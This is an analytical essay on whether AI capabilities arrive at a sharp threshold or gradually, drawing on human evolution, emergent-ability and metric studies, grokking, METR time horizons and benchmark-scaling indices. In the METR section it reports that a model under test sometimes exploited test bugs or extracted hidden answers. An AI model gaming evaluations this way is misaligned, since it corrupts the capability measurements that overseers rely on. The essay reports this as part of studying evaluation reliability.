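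A true threshold exists if each skilled individual has several learners. Suppose each has two, and each learner succeeds with probability p. The number of skilled individuals then changes by an average factor of 2p per generation. If two groups each start with 100 skilled individuals, the one with p = 0.45 would have fewer than one left after 50 generations, while the one with p = 0.55 would have almost 12,000, if enough learners were available. Yet individuals in the second group learn only slightly better than those in the first, and a psychologist who tested one from each might find no important difference.

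On this account, the threshold is in the group's social learning, and no individual mind has to cross one. There is a threshold in the consequences of intelligence but not in its mechanism. The account also explains why the first cities came long after the first brains of modern size, since knowledge takes time to accumulate.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised in a library still doesn't learn to read. Some difference in individual brains had to come first. Yudkowsky imagines engineers transferring skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, and thinks the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Penn and colleagues also believe that language or culture alone can't explain the difference.

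It is hard to test how much deeper the difference goes. Penn and colleagues disagree with the suggestion that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's, but nobody can ethically run the experiment. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts that animals don't reason about relations as humans do, but asks whether external symbols such as words produce the difference. Early studies of the matching test gave this idea some support, since only chimpanzees with language training passed. Later, three orangutans and a gorilla passed without training in symbols, so the test doesn't require them, although symbols may help.

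The cultural account makes it less likely that AI will repeat the human leap. Our ancestors became powerful as they gained access to a growing store of knowledge, whereas developers train language models on that store from the beginning. Developers can also copy everything a model has learned, while an ape's discoveries mostly die with it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI. In the version he criticises, the slow process of evolution created the much faster human mind, and AI training will create a fast inner learner in the same way.

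Yudkowsky thinks another leap is possible even if culture was decisive. People share knowledge slowly and lose much of it on the way, so they may have only just crossed the threshold for accumulating it. AI systems could transfer complete skills and make thousands of copies of their best thinker. He also considers the possibility that going from no accumulation to a little brings most of the benefit and perfecting it adds much less. His counterexample is the printing press, which only improved an existing ability to share knowledge but seems to have helped bring about the industrial revolution.

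### What a single case can establish

The human brain supports general intelligence at our level on about 20 watts. Evolution got from early hominids to us without a hundredfold increase in brain size. Anyone who claims that each small gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in hardware has to explain why this was not true of our ancestors.

The difference between humans and other apes is much weaker evidence of how easy general intelligence is to reach. Only a species that has evolved general intelligence can wonder how likely it was to evolve. Even if it arose on only one planet in a trillion, the people on that planet would still find that it had happened to them. A forecaster therefore can't treat human evolution as a random trial that happened to succeed.

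The difference between humans and other apes also doesn't show that people have crossed the last threshold. Defenders of the threshold model often use Yudkowsky's argument, but he thinks the case for a threshold of generality that humans have already passed is fairly weak. He points out that many people try and fail to learn linear algebra, and he prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed some qualitative thresholds, but he is very doubtful that none remain.

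The absence of a second technological species doesn't help decide between the models either. Christiano suggested in 2021 that humans came to dominate once their culture could advance as fast as evolution was improving their brains, which left too little time for a smarter successor to evolve. On this account, the first species to reach that point would be the only technological one, whether its abilities had arrived in one jump or in many small steps.

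Minds between those of humans and other apes would be much better evidence, but the hominids who had them are extinct. AI developers, by contrast, can save a copy of a system at every stage of its training and test what each copy can do.

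## Do abilities in AI systems arrive suddenly or gradually?

Researchers can see whether an ability appears all at once by testing copies of one system saved during training, or similar systems of increasing size. The answer depends a good deal on how they mark the tests, though some jumps remain even under more forgiving marking.

### The 2022 report of emergent abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its average prediction error falls smoothly as developers give it more computing power and more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but its scores on particular tasks don't always improve as smoothly.

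Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases where scores seemed to jump. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Using results from earlier work, they plotted each model's score against the number of computing operations used to train it. Their main examples were eight tests across five families of models. In each case, scores stayed near the level of random guessing until models reached a certain size, then rose well above that level.

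| Ability | Model family | Parameters where it appeared | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
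| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Even at face value, these results look more like Sloman's many separate breaks than a single threshold. The last ability in the table took about a hundred times as much computation as the first, and arithmetic alone had two jumps.

The sizes in the table also depend on how developers trained the models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tests where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. One team found that a method for teaching models to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

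A score stuck at chance doesn't show that a system lacks some essential component. GPT-3 did poorly on the word-meaning test, and its developers thought its basic design might be the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM later passed the test without the major design changes they had suggested.

### The 2023 reply about metrics

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the tester gives credit only when every step is right, the model passes with probability

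p^L.

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per step rises by 19 percentage points and the pass rate by about 80. In the first row, a model that is right half the time on each step passes only one task in 1,024, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to have no ability at all.

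Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing marking, the ability seemed to appear suddenly on answers of four or five digits. But when they measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones, performance improved steadily as model size increased. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing marking.

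They then looked at the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For one family of models, LaMDA, they switched to a metric that gives partial credit for the probability on the correct option, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in networks that process images by using stricter metrics.

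Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were improving at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which have no long chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer, which is that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 49% to 51%, its answer changes from wrong to right.

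The reply is less helpful to forecasters, because it is easier to find a smooth quantity after a jump than to know in advance which quantity to watch and how high it must rise. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the reply had fully ruled out emergence.

All-or-nothing marking is also sometimes appropriate. A payroll program that gets nine steps out of ten right still pays people the wrong amount. Its owner would benefit little if accuracy per step rose from 50% to 80%, but a great deal if it rose from 90% to 99%. The program's usefulness can therefore jump (a consequence threshold) without a sudden change in how the program works (a mechanism threshold).

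### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some tasks require a network of a minimum size. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process their input through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Scoring the task differently doesn't remove this limit. But the limit applies to one problem at one level of difficulty, so it is weak evidence for a threshold that separates general minds from all others.

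*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind of jump. Developers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues used networks small enough to train 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which affects things like a network's starting values. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

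The smallest networks all failed. At larger sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could usually add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The groups remained distinct on a continuous measure of error, so the marking method did not cause the split. Yet the chance of a run landing in the successful group rose gradually with size.

An invented example shows how this can make progress look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 5.

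| Size of network | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22 | 5 |
| Medium | 40% | 39 | 5 |
| Large | 60% | 56 | 90 |
| Very large | 80% | 73 | 90 |

The average rises by 17 points each time. A developer who trained one network of each size would probably see a leap at some size and might wrongly conclude that the ability requires a network that large.

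Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change, which came earlier. No run succeeded below a certain network size, but just above it a few performed very well. So the task required a minimum network size, though most networks of that size still failed.

Similar groups appeared when researchers partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on text that included exam questions. Models in one group scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others gave valid answers and scored at least as well as random guessing. The jump was real, but it consisted largely of learning the answer format. These experiments used small networks or partial retraining, so they can't show how often the largest models jump this way.

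### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training examples early and learns the general rule much later. Researchers call this *grokking*. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022, using small networks trained on parts of arithmetic tables. In one case, the network got nearly all its training examples right within about a thousand training steps, but it did badly on the rest of the table until about a hundred thousand steps. It then learned to fill in nearly all of it.

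In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did its task, which was addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Early in training it memorised the answers. Later it used a general method, which represented each number as an angle and added two numbers by rotating through one angle and then the other.

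Once the researchers understood this method, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. It grew steadily during the long period when the test score was poor, while memorised answers still interfered with the output. The score rose sharply when training, which penalised large parameters, removed the memorised answers. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, conclude similarly from the wider research that substantial reorganisation can go unseen during long periods of mediocre performance.

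Grokking is a small but clear example of a mechanism forming before its effects show, as defenders of the threshold model expect. But the mechanism grew gradually, which counts against the idea that such mechanisms must form abruptly. The researchers could have predicted the sudden improvement only because they already knew what to measure, and nobody yet knows what to measure for a general planner.

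### How long a task can AI systems complete?

Results on single skills may not carry over to whole systems doing real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. To calculate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent they fitted the curve

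log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here t is the time a person takes, p is the agent's chance of success, and α and β describe the agent. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists later horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is seven and a half doublings, or roughly one every five months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

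METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. By June 2026, cheating had made the estimates even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or extracted hidden answers. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A reader who saw only the largest figure might think there had been an enormous leap in ability.

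In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

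Equal steps on this scale aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress through the easy stretch would say more about the scale than about the system. (The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human time altogether, but its units are harder to interpret.)

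The choice of tasks matters too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with records of real work inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours on METR's tasks. Naam estimates that, at the same success rate, OpenAI's models had a horizon of 16 minutes on research tasks given to them by the company's staff.

### How quickly does one kind of task become possible?

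Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests a simpler curve for METR's data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its chance of finishing is

p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its horizon. On a four-hour task, an agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds 6% of the time. As its horizon doubles to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, its success rate goes to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. Those four doublings would take 28 months at one every seven months, or 16 months at one every four.

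This roughly matches the record on tests with a human baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. In late 2023, for instance, experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts about a year later. A change that fast can surprise a profession, though it still leaves time for several models with scores in between.

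In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked how such progress would look to workers. In a *crashing wave*, a small improvement takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. In a *rising tide*, AI gets somewhat better at short and long tasks together. The two patterns differ in how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, with a steeper fall in a crashing wave.

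The researchers tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the American economy. People with relevant job experience rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager could use it without edits. The answers reached that standard 60% of the time.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Each tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's original data, the drop was 1.08, which would reduce 60% to about 34%. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

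This is good evidence for a tide on these tasks, but it may not extend to every kind of work. The MIT study included only tasks where a language model seemed likely to save time, put all the necessary information in the prompt, and asked for answers of at most 700 words. METR's agents have to take many actions in a row, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the gap, because the MIT study's computer and mathematical tasks had a drop of only 0.29.

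In the MIT data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This figure is easy to misread because the curve is flat. When longer tasks are hardly any harder, a small improvement is enough to double the length. With the MIT slope, a rise in the success rate from 60% to 62% would double it, while METR's slope would require a rise to between 67% and 68%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by changes in success rates.

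Abilities can arrive suddenly or gradually without a threshold in the underlying mechanism. The same smooth improvement in a model could produce a sudden gain in a job full of long, fragile tasks and a gradual one in a job where task length matters little.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have recently risen particularly fast. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured the share of projects where evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

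That is a rise of nearly 39 points in 13 months, but each project either passes or fails as a whole. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the client rejects it if any part is below standard. An agent would need to get 69% of parts right to score 2.5%, and 92% to score 41.3%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but a moderate improvement in reliability could account for most of the rise.

Anthropic's table also lists scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the ten-part assumption, these models would get about 86% of parts right. So AI passed through an intermediate level between failing at nearly all of this work and doing two-fifths of it.

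### Does a fast rise support either model?

A fast rise is mainly evidence about the pace of progress, because developers have been adding computing power, data and research effort very quickly. The intermediate scores are evidence against one version of the threshold model, in which AI systems remain poor at nearly all skilled work until a single leap makes them good at it.

They are weaker evidence against a hidden mechanism threshold because, as grokking shows, test scores can be a poor guide to when a mechanism forms. A smooth total also doesn't establish that each ability arrives gradually. Suppose an index measures the share of 100 projects that an agent can complete. The agent switches from always failing to always succeeding at each project on a different date, and the dates are spread evenly over two years. The index would rise by about four points a month, even though every change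 was a jump. METR's data are somewhat similar. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The spacing between the jumps is more informative, because under the threshold model, abilities that depend on the general mechanism should arrive close together. The jumps on Wei and colleagues' full list are spread over a more than ten-thousandfold range of computation, and in METR's latest tests judgement still lagged behind coding. Defenders of a single threshold can reply that no system has crossed it yet, or that these skills don't depend on the general mechanism. To test that reply, a developer would have to name in advance the abilities that depend on the mechanism, then measure them with partial credit on many saved copies of one system. If all of them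 improved sharply between two neighbouring copies, that would be hard to explain under the staged model.

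## Do AI systems and people find the same tasks hard?

The claim that abilities arrive in a fixed order depends on tasks having the same order of difficulty for people and AI systems. If planning is harder than arithmetic, then any child, adult or machine that can plan should also be able to do arithmetic. The order of difficulty is partly the same for people and AI systems, but the exceptions are large enough to make a single order doubtful.

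### A ladder of tasks

Suppose four people attempt four tasks.

| Test-taker | Count the coins in a photo | Add two large numbers | Solve a quadratic equation | Prove a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | no | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | no |
| Clara | yes | yes | yes | no |
| David | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Everyone who passes a task here also passes all the easier ones, so you can work out from a person's total score exactly which tasks they can do. Psychologists call this pattern a *Guttman scale*, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. With four tasks, only 5 of the 16 possible combinations of passes and failures fit the scale, and with ten tasks, only 11 of 1,024 do.

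A program that can do all the mathematics but can't count the coins would also total three, like Clara, but it would pass a different three tasks. Moving the coins to the top of the ladder doesn't help, because Anna would then pass the hardest task and fail everything below it. No order of the four tasks fits both Anna and the program.

Something similar happens on real tests. People with or studying for doctorates in other fields score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Average test-takers get about 60% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The leading language models of 2025 had the opposite profile. They had passed subject experts on GPQA, but GPT-5 managed only about 10% on the puzzles. (Moravec's paradox, an older observation about robots, describes a similar mismatch.)

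### Difficulty as a matter of chance

People make careless mistakes and lucky guesses, so hardly any real test produces a perfect Guttman scale. *Item response theory*, a set of methods for designing and scoring exams, allows for this by predicting the chance of a correct answer. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Only the gap between them matters.

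| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a statistician takes a table of right and wrong answers and finds the values of θ and β that best explain it. The statistician can then compare two students who answered different questions, as long as the sets of questions given to students overlap enough.

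This version of the theory keeps the shared order of difficulty but allows some reversals. Suppose a student of ability 1 attempts an easy question of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 2. The student has a 27% chance of failing the easy question and a 27% chance of passing the hard one, so both happen about 7% of the time. One such result means little, but if a student kept failing easy questions and passing hard ones, luck would be a poor explanation, and the statistician should suspect that the questions measure different abilities.

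Many versions add a slope, α, for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

When questions differ in slope, their order of difficulty can differ between students even if there is only one ability. Take a question with α = 2 and β = 0, and another with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5. A weak student (θ = −2) has a 2% chance of answering the steep question correctly and a 22% chance on the shallow one. A strong student (θ = 2) has a 98% chance on the steep question and 68% on the shallow one. The steep question is therefore harder for the weak student but easier for the strong one.

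### Giving people and machines the same questions

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took exam questions whose difficulty for people was known from students' results, gave them to 21 language models, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models. They then compared the two orders of difficulty using rank correlation, where 1 means that the orders are the same and 0 means that they are unrelated.

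| Exam | Rank correlation | Share of people's hardest questions that nearly all models got right | Share of people's easiest questions that most models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

("Hardest" and "easiest" mean the top and bottom thirds by human difficulty, and "nearly all" means over 90% of the models.)

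The correlations are weak, partly because of a ceiling effect. About three-quarters of the medical questions were so easy that over 90% of the models got each one right, which leaves little difference in difficulty to rank. But only 36% of the Cambridge questions were that easy for the models, and the correlation there was still only 0.31.

The last column fits the ladder better. A reversal requires a machine to fail something that people find easy, and on these exams it was rare for most of the models to fail the same easy question. They could do nearly everything a weak student could do, plus much that a strong student couldn't. However, these were written exams, which suit language models.

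*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from thousands of models on six sets of questions to compare each question's difficulty for the models with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of these measures had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. The highest correlation, 0.56, was with the length of the answer in a set of competition mathematics problems. Answer length is only a rough guide to what people find hard, so even this correlation is limited evidence that models and people find the same problems hard.

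Other comparisons show more agreement. On 200 Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three human attempts failed and 47% of those on which all three succeeded. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the first group. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which the order of difficulty for models largely matches the order for people, though how closely varies widely between subjects and tests.

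The clearest reversals come from changing how a test looks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten AI models on three psychological tests, each adapted into text and picture versions. One test, Raven's matrices, shows a grid of patterns with a piece missing. People score about 81% on the picture version, but a pilot group of nine got only about 44% when the patterns were strings of symbols. The models did better with text than with pictures. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the two versions used different puzzles and the pilot group was very small.

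In another test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. People found it hard to remember where they had looked, but scored almost perfectly once they had a record of their moves. The models had this record from the start, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. When Haznitrama and colleagues added a text description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99. People and models can therefore fail the same test for different reasons, and a change that makes it easy for one may not help the other. This suggests that "spatial working memory" isn't a single stage that a machine either has or hasn't reached.

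### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used single scale for AI systems, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method similar to item response theory. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the basic formula is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare a model tested only on recent benchmarks with one tested only on old ones, as long as other models' scores link the two sets.

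This method treats a whole benchmark as one question, unlike an ordinary exam analysis. It uses a model's average score and ignores which questions the model got right. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two equal halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions stay the same.

The scores have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scales all other scores to match. On a chart by Globaia, the best score rises from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

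Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, but they use one for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounts for about 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models beat their predicted scores on a test of fixing software and fell short on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

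### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

A single scale works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human mental tests.

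Some of the agreement comes from time. Among children aged two to twelve, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, AI models from 2019 are worse at nearly everything than models from 2025. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how much this matters using 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for about 75% of the variance the benchmarks had in common, and about 60% after adjusting for release date. Much of the pattern therefore remains among models of similar age.

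Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the others. The methods that predicted best did somewhat better with three factors than with one, even though only one factor was worth keeping under the standard statistical rule. Another type of method favoured the single factor. So one dimension can dominate while smaller differences still matter for particular tasks.

The first component's dominance may also be temporary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 to early 2024 and 64% after reasoning models arrived. These figures come from groups of eight and four models, which is far too few to establish a trend.

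The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is much smaller and statistically borderline. It gives positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the large component exists. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The small component, Claudiness, is slight evidence for the contingent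 world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics.

An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would be better evidence. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure which tests developers prepared for.

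If the order in which AI systems gain abilities depends on developers' choices, a fixed order is hard to defend, because a developer with different customers could produce a different one. If the order reflects a single underlying ability, a fixed order is more plausible. But this wouldn't favour the threshold model over the staged one, because that ability could grow smoothly or appear all at once.

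These correlations between models cannot settle whether machines and people find the same tasks hard. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method of evaluation, points out that this kind of analysis detects only differences within the group it examines. If every model in the group lacks an ability, the analysis cannot detect that ability, even if every person has it. The rival method first rates how much each task requires of 18 abilities, then uses test results to build a profile of each model. This avoids the problem, provided that the 18 include the right abilities.

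### Four axes instead of one

To compare machines with people, an extension of the Epoch index from September 2026 added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single-axis version had worked only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI. The extension restored them and gave each test-taker four abilities:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

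Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, the four values of a are how much the benchmark depends on each, d is its difficulty, and c is the score from guessing (0.25 on a test with four options). Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one, as in the ten-ability AGI score. The builders also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions made worse predictions.

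The builders named each axis after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
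| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | no useful comparison |

("Skilled generalists" are capable, educated people who aren't specialists in the subject of the test.)

Four axes predicted the data much better than one. The builders compared versions by how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting, using a logarithmic measure. The four-axis version beat the single-axis version by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, and beat a three-axis version by about 191. This is strong evidence that a single axis can't describe both people and machines, as the reversals between puzzles and science questions would suggest.

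The scientific result is the best supported. On GPQA Diamond, experts in the relevant subject score 81% and the best model scored 95%. On a set of chemistry questions about hazardous knowledge, the figures were 43% and 81%. But these tests reward broad knowledge of a field, which is very different from doing research. A chemist who has spent ten years on one kind of catalyst may do badly on such a test and still be the right person to design the next experiment on that catalyst.

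The other results depend more on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The builders therefore added two assumptions. One was a strict rule that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee at least as good as any of its members. The other was a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. The runs agreed on one set of axes only with both assumptions in place.

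The claim that experts still lead on abstract puzzles rests largely on the model's assumption that experts can't be worse than generalists. The human data include ARC-AGI scores for average people and for science and engineering graduates, but no scores for domain experts on any of the three benchmarks that define the puzzle axis. The assumption may be true, but an expert in contract law has no obvious advantage at coloured-grid puzzles. The model also can't be used to test whether people form a ladder, because much of that ladder is built into it.

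Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, with the best models still below average people on puzzles but close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the data don't determine which is right. People also come out ahead on old question-answering tests, but that result is even less informative because nobody had run those benchmarks on a leading model since about mid-2024.

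The comparison on puzzles may also be out of date, because it predates GPT-6 Astra and its high scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Capability has no natural unit

Even if everyone agreed on one axis and on the order of systems along it, there would still be no agreed distance between them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal amounts of capability. Temperature does have equal units, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. A student who goes from 40% to 60% on a mathematics test has improved, but there is no reason to think a rise from 60% to 80% would be an equal improvement in mathematics.

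Without equal units, the data can't show where a step is. Here are five imaginary systems on two scales.

| System | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 90 |
| E | 50 | 100 |

Progress is steady on one scale but jumps between systems C and D on the other. Both scales rank the systems in the same order, so if the tests establish only that order, neither scale is more correct.

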